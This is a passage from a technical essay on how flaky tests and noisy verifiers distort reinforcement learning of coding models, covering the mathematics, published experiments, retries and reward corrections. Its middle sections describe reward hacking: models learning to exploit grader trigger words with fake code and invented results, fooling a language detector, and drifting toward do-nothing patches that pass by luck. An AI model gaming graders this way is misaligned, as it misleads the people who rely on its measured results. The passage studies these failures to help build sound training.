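The last step is to validate tasks under realistic load. Before training, Yan and colleagues run the reference-patch and no-edit checks twice with the job's own settings. This takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task, or 600 to 1,400 for 10,000 tasks. To include the effect of load, a builder should run the checks with as many sandboxes as training will use, and with the model running if it shares their machines. A task that passes alone but fails under load probably needs more memory or a longer time limit, and the builder need not discard it.

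Load can also change during a run, for example when another job starts on the same cluster. A trainer can watch for this by grading a few reference patches alongside the model's own work. If they normally pass 99% of the time and the rate drops to 90%, the tests or the infrastructure must be at fault, because the model did not write those patches.

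## Does this noise slow learning, or change what is learned?

Some wrong rewards remain even when the tests and the cluster have passed every check. In most published experiments, random errors slow a model's learning without teaching it any particular bad habit, although the model is still weaker when training stops. Errors that recur whenever a solution has a certain feature can do more damage, because the model may learn to produce or avoid that feature. Flaky failures mostly resemble random errors. But the evidence for these effects comes from theory and artificial noise, and there seems to be no published experiment that trains a model on naturally flaky tests.

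### How much a verdict still tells the model

*Rate or Fate?* summarizes a grader's random errors in one number. Let $\delta_{FN}$ be the probability that the grader rejects a correct solution, and $\delta_{FP}$ the probability that it rewards a wrong one. Then

$$J = 1-\delta_{FN}-\delta_{FP}$$

Youden's index is the probability that a correct solution passes minus the probability that a wrong one does. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the code is correct. It is negative if wrong solutions pass more often than correct ones.

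The same number appears in GRPO's advantages. In a large group, let $q$ be the share of rollouts that receive a reward of 1. The mean reward is then $q$, and the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. A correct solution has an expected reward of $1-\delta_{FN}$, and a wrong one has an expected reward of $\delta_{FP}$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by $\sigma$ gives their expected advantages, which differ by

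$$\frac{(1-\delta_{FN})-q}{\sigma}-\frac{\delta_{FP}-q}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

The paper then treats training on one task as a continuous process. If $p$ is the share of correct solutions and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of learning. If $J$ is positive, the model improves until it always solves the task. If $J$ is zero, it drifts at random, and if $J$ is negative, it gets steadily worse. As long as $J$ stays above zero, noise affects the rate of learning but not its fate, which is the result the title refers to.

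In the running example, the grader rejects 5% of correct solutions. A patch that leaves the bug in place always fails the two fail-to-pass tests, so $J$ is 0.95. The table gives $J$ for this example and three others from earlier sections. These values ignore wrong patches that pass because the tests are incomplete.

| Example | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions rewarded | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
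| Running example | 5% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 40 tests with a flake rate of 0.5% each | 18% | 0% | 0.82 |
| Thread bug whose test passes in 30% of runs without a fix | 0% | 30% | 0.70 |
| No real bug, and a test that fails half the time | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Ordinary flakiness therefore leaves $J$ well above zero. Only the task with no real bug has nothing to teach.

$J$ alone understates the slowdown late in training, because $\sigma$ changes too. When tests are stable and nearly every rollout passes, $\sigma$ becomes small, which magnifies the few remaining failures. False failures keep $\sigma$ from shrinking. Putting the running example into the formula gives these speeds:

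| Correct rollouts | Learning speed compared with stable tests |
|---|---|
| 10% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 70% |
| 99% | 40% |

The paper derives that, without false negatives, the share of wrong solutions eventually falls as the inverse square of training time, so training for ten times as many steps cuts it to a hundredth of its value. If there are any false negatives, the same increase eventually cuts it only to a tenth.

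These results assume that updates are small, that every correct solution has the same chance of rejection, and that the model already solves the task occasionally. They also assume no penalty for moving away from the original model, though many trainers add one, called a KL penalty, to keep training stable. With this penalty, according to the same paper, the model settles at a success rate that depends on $J$, so noise does change the final result.

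Very different situations can also have the same average $J$. In the earlier case, where an expired date breaks one task out of 20, the average is 0.95, as in the running example, but the model learns nothing from the broken task and learns from the other 19 at full speed.

### What happened in the code experiments

To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with three billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. They used GRPO with groups of eight and changed the verdict on each rollout at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The model solved 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems before training.

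| $J$ | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions rewarded | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. When the grader rejected 70% of the model's correct programs, the model still improved, but by only 3.2 points, compared with 8.0 with clean rewards. The paper predicts that the noisy runs would eventually catch up, but they were still behind when the experiment stopped after two passes through the data.

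### Four ways to reverse 10% of the results

Plesner and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on flaky tests, because they varied which test results were wrong together. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each, using 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. Each group had 16 rollouts, and the reward was the share of tests passed, with a small penalty for an answer that contained no code block. They reversed 10% of the test results in four ways, drawing new errors each time the model was given a problem, and used the true results for validation.

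In the table, the third column is a calculation from the 10% noise rate, and the reward columns give averages over the runs.

| What each random error reverses | Runs | Groups without any error | Best reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 4 | 100% | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| All tests for the whole group | 6 | 90% | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| One test for the whole group | 2 | 73% | 0.893 | 0.881 |
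| All tests for one rollout | 2 | 19% | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| One test for one rollout | 2 | 0.6% | 0.854 | 0.852 |

The untrained model scored 0.487, so all four noisy versions kept most of the gain from training. Scattered errors lowered the final reward by about three points, while errors shared by a whole group lowered it by almost nothing. A second model, GLM4 9B, also did worse with scattered errors, although most of its settings had only one run.

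This difference comes from how GRPO compares rollouts, not from $J$, which is 0.8 in all four cases because each test result has a 10% chance of being wrong. When errors reverse whole groups of results, nine groups in ten push the model in the right direction and one pushes it the opposite way, so the average push is 80% as strong as with clean rewards. Scattered errors change which rollouts in a group look best, and with 48 test results per group, almost every group has at least one error.

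The difference between group-wide and scattered errors is probably greatest once the model has mastered a problem. If all 16 rollouts are correct and an error reverses the whole group, every reward becomes 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. If the errors are scattered, about four of the 16 correct programs lose part of their score, and training pushes the model away from them. The average reward was almost 0.9 by the end of clean training, so many of the groups must have been close to all correct.

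A thread race or an unseeded random number usually makes one test fail in one rollout, so ordinary flakes resemble the last row of the table. But Plesner and colleagues used heavy noise and also turned failures into passes, which flaky tests rarely do. Under an all-or-nothing rule, three tests that each flake 10% of the time would reject 27% of correct solutions, compared with 5% in the running example. The loss for a task like the running example is probably smaller than three points.

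Noise may also have done less harm in this experiment than it would in real training for two other reasons. Partial credit meant that one wrong result changed the reward by only a third. The model also saw each problem about 33 times, so errors on the same problem had many chances to cancel out. Coding agents can see each task far fewer times in training. Li and colleagues collected 24,000 rollouts in groups of eight for 3,472 tasks, which is less than one group per task on average. Errors can still cancel across tasks that teach similar skills, but no one has measured how well this works.

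Plesner and colleagues tested other noise rates only with errors that reverse a whole group. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the reward was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 at 20%, 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, it fell to 0.355 and varied greatly between runs. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. These figures come from the mildest noise structure, so they don't establish that 20% flakiness is harmless.

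A further series of single runs is more informative about outages. In these runs, the team drew false failures and false passes separately for each group. When half of the groups had their passes turned into failures and 5% had their failures turned into passes, the best reward was 0.896, almost the same as with clean training, even though about half of the groups had no usable signal apart from the penalty for missing code. An outage that covers whole groups seems mainly to waste computing time, at least when the model will see the same problems again. An outage that hits only part of a group is more like the scattered errors.

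### How the training method changes the damage

A flake can also have a larger effect when a training method compares fewer results. In Li and colleagues' replay method, the advantage at a replayed step is the original attempt's reward minus the reward of an attempt that took a different action there, so it depends on only two results.

If both attempts solve the running example, the correct advantage is 0. But there is a 9.5% chance that exactly one of them fails because of the flaky test, which makes the advantage +1 or −1. The model would then learn that one action was much better than the other, although both worked. When trained with the replay method on tasks that had passed the team's stability check, the model solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% for ordinary GRPO, although replay used more computing time. This comparison measures the method's benefit on stable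 tasks, not the effect of flaky rewards.

### Results that look less forgiving

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, an abstract for a 2026 machine learning conference, reports evidence against the idea that more computing can make up for noise. The experiment trained two small versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with false positives and false negatives added to the rewards. Increasing the number of rollouts per problem did not close the accuracy gap caused by the noise, and each further increase helped much less than the one before.

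This is stronger evidence against a practical hope than against the theory. Extra rollouts make a group's average more precise but do not increase $J$. The theory's main prediction is about what happens after enough training steps, so testing it would require running the noisy version for much longer.

Gupta and Joshi cite further results that vary widely between models. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, and 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though $J$ was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues trained with a KL penalty and without one of GRPO's usual safeguards against large updates, and found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. When they restored the safeguard in a short test, the noisy result improved by about six points.

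Since flakes mostly cause false failures, it also matters whether these do more or less harm than false passes. Experiments have given conflicting results. The GSM8K study found that false failures reduced accuracy faster, whereas *Rate or Fate?* found the opposite at $J$ = 0.3. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and found that false failures did more harm to one model and false passes did more harm to the other.

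| Experiment | Noise rate | Clean | Only false negatives | Only false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rate or Fate?*, Qwen2.5-3B | 70% | 20.8% | 16.0% | 14.6% |
| Egashira and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 85.6% | 84.1% | 82.2% |
| Egashira and colleagues, OLMo3-7B | 50% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 87.4% |

The formula for the advantage gap may partly explain this. In the first experiment, the model solved about 13% of problems at the start. At that rate, with $J$ = 0.3, the gap $J/\sigma$ is 1.55 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if all are false positives. At a success rate of 90%, the gaps are 0.68 and 1.76 respectively. False failures therefore do little harm while successes are rare, because the few passes still stand out, but do more when most rollouts are correct. This fits the first row and the weak result for OLMo3-7B, which solved most of its problems by the end. It doesn't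 fully explain why the other arithmetic model behaved differently.

The slowdown should be fairly small for difficult repository tasks. The agent trained by Golubev and colleagues solved 39% of its benchmark by the end of training. At that success rate, the formula gives a slowdown of about 4% for the running example. But 39% is an average, and the slowdown would be much larger on tasks that the agent already solves nearly every time.

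### When the same error keeps returning

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict Plesner's. They were responding to reports that a model could improve at mathematics even when every reference answer was wrong. They checked the data behind one such report and removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers because they were actually right or had other faults. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems.

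Models trained with wrong answers for every problem averaged 9.8 points lower in accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks than models trained on clean data. With wrong answers for 10% of the problems, the gap was 1.5 points. The team also corrected a set of 600 tasks in which a model writes database queries, where 372 of the tasks had contained errors by human annotators. Models trained on the original set were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected one.

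Both results can be true because they involve different kinds of noise. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, whereas a wrong reference answer stays wrong. The wrong answers in the mathematics experiment came from the model's own earlier mistakes, so the model already tended to produce them. For such a problem, the grader rejects every correct answer and rewards a common wrong one. $J$ is then negative for that problem, even if it is positive for the whole dataset.

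A flaky test does not behave like this, since its next result may be right. A test that always fails in the training environment is persistent, but it normally rejects every patch, so it gives learning no direction. The closest equivalent in repository tasks is a test that consistently accepts a particular wrong patch, or one that rejects correct patches unless they match an unstated detail. Zhu and Kang's figures are therefore a better guide to the harm from badly specified tests than from flaky ones.

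### When the model can trigger the error

Egashira and colleagues studied grading errors that depend on the content of the model's answer. In one setting, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", even if the arithmetic was wrong. Qwen3-1.7B learned to write imitation Python code with an invented result, and its true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word but mostly kept doing the arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

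The total error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. In a larger comparison of trigger phrases, the outcome depended more on how often the model already used the phrase and whether answers containing it tended to be correct. A phrase that tended to appear in wrong answers could ruin training if the model already used it often. If the model seldom used it, the phrase usually faded away because the model earned more reward by solving the problem.

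The most relevant result for flaky tests comes from triggers that worked only some of the time. When "python" earned a false reward in 80% of cases, training was much slower, but the model no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the model did not exploit the trigger and learned almost as fast as with a perfect grader. The plateaus caused by other triggers also became less severe as false rewards became rarer, but the paper does not report that they disappeared.

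A likely reason is that an unreliable trick earns less reward on average than a real solution. In the earlier thread-bug example, a patch that changes nothing is rewarded in 30% of runs, while a correct patch is always rewarded. If the model can find correct patches, training should favour them.

If the model cannot yet fix the bug, no correct fix outscores the rollouts that pass by luck. Suppose half of its rollouts leave the program alone and pass 30% of the time, while the other half break a different test and never pass. Training then favours doing nothing. This follows from arithmetic, and no experiment has tested it with an intermittent bug. The effect would matter most if many tasks had the same weakness, because the model could then learn a general habit of doing nothing.

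Rejecting correct answers did less harm in the arithmetic experiments. When the grader rejected correct answers that used a certain mathematical notation, Qwen3-1.7B learned to avoid the notation and finished at 85.2%, close to the clean result. In an extreme version, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B added repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. Both models recovered much of their accuracy but also learned unwanted habits.

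### The missing experiment

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders, with a search that ran to September 2026. They conclude that there are not yet any training studies of "agentic verification", which includes testing repository patches. None of the training experiments in their main comparison uses naturally flaky tests. Companies may have run such experiments privately, and others may have been published since the search.

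The closest public experiment with naturally faulty tests is in Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. It compares the original MBPP tests, about three per problem, with about 105 additional tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems, using each set of tests as the reward in five runs of 400 steps and keeping everything else the same.

The original tests often accepted programs that the larger test set rejected, which raised the training reward by 8.4 points. But on new problems, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points, and the experiment makes a gap above 0.75 points unlikely. The share of false rewards did not grow during training. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and training did not seem to teach it to seek out weak tests.

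These errors were persistent false passes, whereas flakes are mostly false failures that vary between runs. The study still shows that a real fault in a test suite need not cause the collapse seen with an artificial trigger word. The programs were short and the model small, so the result may not hold for an agent that can explore a whole repository.

Evidence from large training systems is less controlled. The KAT-Coder team's runs became more stable after it repaired its sandboxes, as described earlier, but the repairs fixed timeouts, reversed rewards and missing output together, so the improvement can't be used to measure how much the flaky verdicts had harmed training.

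### Can a model learn to avoid flaky failures?

A model can change the odds of a flake by changing the program under test. For example, it could write code that runs faster, retries failed requests, avoids a network call or waits for a slow operation to finish. It normally cannot change the hidden tests themselves, because the grader restores them before running them.

For example, a model could make the earlier server test, which allows two seconds for the launch, more reliable by adding a wait to the program itself:

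```python
def launch_in_background():
    server = start_process()
    while not server.is_online():     # added by the model
        time.sleep(0.1)
    return server
```

The test now passes even if the server needs ten seconds. But the function no longer does its job, since the rest of the program has to wait until the server is ready. In another project, waiting might be the right design. The reward is the same in both cases, unless another test checks that the function returns immediately.

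To calculate the incentive for such changes, suppose every rollout solves a task, but half of the patches fail the flaky test 5% of the time and the other half fail it 1% of the time. In a large group, the average reward is 0.97 and the standard deviation is 0.171. The expected advantages of the two kinds of patch therefore differ by 0.04 divided by 0.171, or about 0.23. When tests are stable and half the rollouts are correct, the gap between correct and wrong solutions is 2. The push toward the more reliable patch is about an eighth as strong as that, even though both kinds of patch are correct.

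A small difference in failure rates is also hard to detect. Reliably distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 1% rate takes about 280 rollouts of each kind, so the differences seen in eight or 16 rollouts per task will mostly be due to chance. The model is therefore more likely to learn a habit that helps on many tasks, such as adding retries to network code, than a trick for one test.

Experiments support parts of this argument. Egashira and colleagues showed that models can learn to avoid false negatives when the grader applies the same rule every time. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* showed that models can learn to write faster programs when speed earns a reward. Nobody has shown that the weak and irregular reward from avoiding flaky failures can produce either effect.

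*Rate or Fate?* also predicts that GRPO gradually concentrates on one correct approach, normally the one the model used most at the start, even when all correct approaches earn the same reward. If two approaches start out almost equally common, a slightly lower flake rate could decide which one the model ends up using. The model would still solve the task, and its benchmark score might not change, but it would have learned a different way to write the program. The effect of unequal flake rates is an inference that still needs a test, because the theory assumes that all correct solutions have equal error rates.

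## What can training do about the noise that remains?

The simplest remedy is to rerun the tests before using the result. In the running example, a correct patch has a 5% chance of failing one run and a 0.25% chance of failing two in a row, so a single retry after each failure would prevent 95% of the false negatives. But a retry also gives wrong patches another chance to pass. If a fail-to-pass test passes on the unfixed program in 10% of runs, a patch that fixes nothing has a 19% chance of earning the reward with one retry.

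A majority vote over three runs reduces both errors. The table compares the rules for a task with both flaws. $J$ is the probability that a correct patch passes minus the probability that a wrong one does.

| Rule | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches rewarded | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 5% | 10% | 0.85 |
| One retry after a failure | 0.25% | 19% | 0.81 |
| Majority of three runs | 0.7% | 2.8% | 0.96 |
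| Both of two runs must pass | 9.75% | 1% | 0.89 |

Here a retry makes the reward less informative than a single run. If one run rejects correct patches with probability $r$ and rewards wrong ones with probability $g$, a retry raises $J$ only when $r(1-r) > g(1-g)$, which for error rates below one half means $r > g$. When only pass-to-pass tests are flaky, a patch that leaves the bug in place never passes. A retry then gives a $J$ of 0.998, slightly better than the 0.993 from a majority vote.

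Retrying failures also takes less sandbox time than a majority vote. Suppose 10,000 rollouts each need three minutes of testing, or 500 sandbox-hours in total, and wrong patches never pass. Retrying every failure once raises the total to 810 hours if 40% of the patches are correct, and to about 570 if 90% are. A majority vote that stops when the first two runs agree takes between 1,000 and 1,050 hours in either case. Retries therefore add the least time when the model solves most of its attempts, which is also when the largest share of failures is false.

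A grader can combine the two rules by retrying failed pass-to-pass tests and taking a majority vote on the few fail-to-pass tests. It should rerun the suite in the original order, because a victim test that runs alone will pass even if the model's patch has turned another test into a polluter.

Retries can also hide real bugs. If a patch introduces a race condition that makes a test fail in 30% of runs, the patch earns the reward 70% of the time with a single run and 91% of the time if a failed test is retried once. One precaution is to retry only tests that have failed intermittently with the reference patch.

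All of this assumes that the second run is independent of the first. During an outage, an immediate retry will probably fail too. *Code-A1* (2026), which trains one model to write code and another to write tests, makes at most five attempts and waits 60 seconds between them. Retrying on a different host also helps. Retries don't help if the environment lacks a package that the patch needs.

### When there is no verdict

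Sometimes the sandbox fails before the tests can evaluate the patch, and the trainer has to decide what reward to record. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a model trained to write GPU programs and chip designs. Some of its graders mistakenly counted a test program as passing if it stopped without printing a failure, while others gave the model bad rewards for infrastructure failures. The repaired system retries only the system failures on a fixed list. If there is still no verdict, it records −1, which means "no information" and lies outside the normal reward range of 0 to 1.

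The trainer then has to exclude that rollout from both the group's mean and the update. The table shows the advantages for a group of eight rollouts, of which four passed, three failed and one has no verdict.

| Treatment of the missing verdict | Passing rollouts | Failing rollouts | Rollout without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the mean and the update | +0.87 | −1.15 | None |
| Counted as 0 in the mean, left out of the update | +1.00 | −1.00 | None |
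| Counted as a failure | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Marker of −1 used as a reward by mistake | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |

The difference matters more if the other seven rollouts all pass. Leaving the missing verdict out of the mean gives them an advantage of 0, which is correct. Counting it as 0 gives each an advantage of +0.38, although there was no worse solution to compare them with.

*ClawGym II* (2026), a training system for agents, excludes rollouts with explicit sandbox failures from both the advantage calculation and the update. Du and colleagues give such rollouts zero weight in the update, but their formula takes the mean over the whole group. The failed rollouts can therefore still shift the advantages of the others unless the program removes them first.

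*Code-A1* gives a reward of 0 to samples that remain unresponsive after five attempts. According to the paper, this produces an advantage of 0 because all rollouts in the group share the same reward. That is true if the whole group is unresponsive, but if only one rollout is affected and the other seven pass, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as after a flaky failure.

When the reward depends on speed, a trainer can't simply fill in a missing measurement from another machine. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* used 36,660 pairs of measurements to try to convert timings from the training machines into timings from a separate test cluster, but the conversion predicted new timings less accurately than the average would have.

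The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge model that reviews rollouts that have passed the automated checks and can veto their reward. In the strict configuration, a rollout fails if the judge remains unavailable after retries. This prevents unreviewed rollouts from earning a reward, but creates a false negative whenever the patch was correct. If the judge were unavailable for 5% of requests, this configuration would reject as many correct patches as the flaky test in the running example.

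### How leaving rollouts out can bias training

Discarding invalid rollouts is harmless only if every kind of solution is equally likely to produce an invalid rollout. Suppose some correct patches need so much memory that the sandbox crashes in 30% of their runs. Discarding the crashed runs avoids penalizing these patches, but training still reinforces them 30% less often than correct patches that need less memory.

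Golubev and colleagues warn against the common practice of discarding attempts that exceed the model's maximum text length. In their training, the agent was often repeating itself in these attempts. If the trainer discards them, the agent is not penalised for the repetition, so it doesn't learn to stop and can repeat itself more often.

For example, suppose 40% of rollouts pass, 40% submit a wrong patch and 20% loop until they run out of time. If the loops receive a reward of 0, they get an advantage of −0.82, the same as a wrong patch. If the trainer leaves the loops out, wrong patches get −1 and loops get no penalty. On a task the model can rarely solve, looping then becomes safer than submitting a patch.

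A fixed list of system errors, as in *iCoder-27B*, limits this problem because any failure not on the list still counts against the model. Timeouts and memory shortages are harder to classify, since either the cluster or the patch can cause them. Grading the reference patch on the same host can help. If that run finishes in its normal time, the model's patch is the more likely cause.

Golubev and colleagues mainly dealt with flakiness before training. They ran the tests 50 times and removed tasks with inconsistent results. Fifty runs would have a 92% chance of catching the flaky test in the running example. This check and filters for task size, unclear issues and invalid references reduced their pool from 21,336 tasks to 7,249.

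Later in training, they also removed tasks that the agent had never solved or had solved at least about two thirds of the time, leaving 2,028. They did this to make training harder, but it probably reduced noise too. It removes tasks that always fail because of a broken environment, and tasks where the agent succeeds so often that many of its failures are false. If the tests reject 5% of correct solutions and the observed success rate is two thirds, about a tenth of the failures are false.

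### Partial credit

Rewarding the share of tests passed reduces the harm from a single flaky failure in a mixed group. Suppose four of eight rollouts fix the bug in the running example and the other four do not, but one of the correct patches fails the flaky test. Under the all-or-nothing rule, that patch gets an advantage of −0.77, the same as the wrong ones. With partial credit, it scores 39/40 and the wrong patches score 38/40. Its advantage is then +0.13, while the wrong patches get −0.94 and the other correct ones get +1.21.

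But partial credit also changes what the model learns to do. A patch that does nothing already earns 95% of the full reward, because all 38 pass-to-pass tests pass. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks three other tests earns only 92.5%. If no rollout solves the task completely, training will favour doing nothing over a promising attempt.

A builder could rescale the reward so that doing nothing earns 0 and passing everything earns 1. With only two fail-to-pass tests, each would then be worth 0.5, and a correct patch would lose that much to a single flake. It is therefore hard to reward small steps while ignoring small errors.

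Golubev and colleagues suggest that future work explore rewards for passing some of the tests, because a single reward at the end of a long session does not show which actions were useful. This problem is separate from flakiness.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a trainer knows how often the grader makes mistakes, it can adjust the reward so that the errors cancel on average. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive such a correction. With $r$ as the observed reward and the error rates $\delta_{FN}$ and $\delta_{FP}$ from the previous section, the corrected reward is

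$$\hat r = \frac{r-\delta_{FP}}{J}, \qquad J = 1-\delta_{FN}-\delta_{FP}$$

A correct solution has an average observed reward of $1-\delta_{FN}$. Subtracting $\delta_{FP}$ leaves $J$, and dividing by $J$ gives 1. A wrong solution has an average observed reward of $\delta_{FP}$, so its corrected average is 0. In the running example, a pass becomes 1/0.95, or about 1.053, and a failure stays at 0. Correct patches pass 95% of the time, so their corrected rewards average 1.

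This correction needs both error rates, and dividing by a small $J$ magnifies random variation. Cai and colleagues also propose a version that needs only the false-negative rate. To illustrate the principle, suppose a passing rollout gets a weight of $\delta_{FN}$ and a failing one gets $-(1-\delta_{FN})$. A correct solution then averages 0 and a wrong one averages $-J$, so training makes wrong solutions less likely without rewarding or penalizing correct ones on average.

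According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate by sending about a tenth of rejected mathematics answers to a small second model. In a test where the grader rejected certain answer formats, the corrected version scored 31.2 and the uncorrected one 20.4. With real graders, the method gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the ordinary reward. It failed, even when given the true error rates, when the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's own mistakes.

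Neither correction has any effect if the trainer applies it before computing ordinary GRPO advantages. Subtracting the same number from every reward lowers the mean by that number, and dividing every reward by $J$ also divides the standard deviation by $J$. With seven passes and one flaky failure, the corrected rewards are 1.053 and 0. Their mean is 0.921 and standard deviation 0.348, so the failed rollout's advantage is still −2.65.

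El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, avoid this by changing the divisor. One version uses Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so the factor $1/J$ remains. The other divides by an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation. It gets this estimate by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that the known error rates should have caused. Gupta and Joshi write that both teams apply their corrections after group normalization, but El Mansouri and colleagues' algorithm corrects the rewards before normalization and relies on the new divisor.

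The table shows results for the Dr. GRPO version with artificial errors. The first four rows use the school mathematics set GSM8K, and the last uses a harder set called MATH.

| Model | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy without noise | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10% | 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10% | 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
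| Qwen3-0.6B | 40% | 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% | 50% | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 40% | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

The correction helped in every row, but better rewards may not be the only reason. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all problems, so their Dr. GRPO version multiplies every advantage by the same number. In plain gradient descent, a higher learning rate with a weaker KL penalty would have the same effect. The main comparison has no baseline tuned this way. Giving the reward more weight might also explain why the corrected Llama model beat the one trained without noise, which El Mansouri and colleagues attribute to a regularizing effect.

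Another doubt comes from a test that corrected the rewards but kept GRPO's usual divisor. This should have left the advantages almost unchanged, yet with one reward model, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. The drop probably reflects random variation between runs, although the paper takes it as evidence that the new divisor is necessary. It is larger than the gain from the full correction, which raised accuracy to 79.1% (3.7 percentage points compared with 2.6).

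In the code experiments, the reward came from a model that judged programs without running them. It accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23% of correct ones. The correction raised accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% for one trained model and from 8.6% to 8.7% for the other. To estimate the error rates, the researchers set aside 20% of the data and inserted bugs into half of the correct programs. They did not test the method on flaky tests.

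The correction helps little with ordinary flakiness. In the running example, it would multiply the Dr. GRPO advantages by 1.05, whereas one retry would remove nearly all the false failures. The correction also doesn't identify which failures were false, so it slightly increases the penalty for a falsely failed rollout, and other updates have to balance that out.

The version with the new divisor is less predictable in small groups. With seven passes and one flaky failure, the failed rollout's advantage becomes about −3.07 instead of −2.65. If the whole suite's flake rate is 18%, as in the earlier example of 40 slightly flaky tests, the estimated variance for the same group is negative. The algorithm then replaces it with a small positive number chosen by the trainer, and the size of the advantages depends mostly on that number.

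### Do errors in a group occur independently?

Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the solution is correct and, at most, on the task. The variance estimate also assumes that errors within a group are independent. Xin (2026) tested this second assumption in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, using eight answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to each of 24,998 mathematics problems. The grader's errors clustered by problem with a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no clustering and 1 means that the grader is either right about all eight answers to a problem or wrong about all eight.

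Xin converts the correlation into an effective group size with a formula from survey statistics:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{8}{1+(8-1)\times 0.53} \approx 1.70$$

Averaging over eight answers therefore reduces grading noise only about as much as averaging over 1.7 answers with independent errors. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and close to zero for answers with units. This fits the idea that graders tend to reject a particular notation every time, since answers to the same problem often share a notation.

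The correlation of 0.53 could arise because errors on the same problem influence one another, or because some problems are harder to grade than others. Mixing hard and easy problems creates a correlation even if errors are independent within each problem. Xin did not separate the two explanations. The same would happen with code if one task in 20 had an expired date and the rest were stable. The correlation across all tasks would be 1, and a correction based on the average error rate of 5% would be wrong for every task. It would slightly enlarge the advantages for the stable tasks and could not recover any signal from the broken one.

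Errors from flaky tests probably range from almost uncorrelated, when thread races cause them, to very highly correlated, when outages do. There is no published measurement of this correlation for code, but a trainer could make one by grading the same correct patches several times, both in one batch and on different days. If errors are shared, rewards within a group vary less than they would with independent errors, so the correction subtracts too much variance and makes the remaining advantages too large.

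Another approach is to learn only from the more reliable kind of verdict. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this to graders that are nearly always right when they reject an answer but often wrong when they accept one. It uses the rejected answers as counterexamples and does not treat the accepted ones as proven correct.

As the model improves, false failures from flaky tests make up a growing share of all failures, so passes eventually become more reliable than failures. Learning only from passes late in training would avoid the false failures, but it would still reward incorrect patches that pass because the tests are incomplete.

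### Watching for flakes during training

Retries also provide direct evidence of instability when the same patch fails and then passes. In the running example, when 90% of rollouts are correct, this happens about once in every three groups of eight attempts. The log should include the test name, host, time and image version to show whether the failures are tied to a test, a machine or an outage.

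The trainer can then quarantine a suspicious task and stop using it until somebody has checked it. The decision should depend on whether the reference patch fails or identical patches get different results. A rule based only on the model's success rate would also remove tasks that are simply difficult. One possible rule is to run the reference patch 20 times and quarantine the task if it fails at least three times. This catches a task with a 20% rejection rate 79% of the time, but one with a 5% rate only 8% of the time. That may be acceptable if the grader uses retries, which already handle a 5% rate well.

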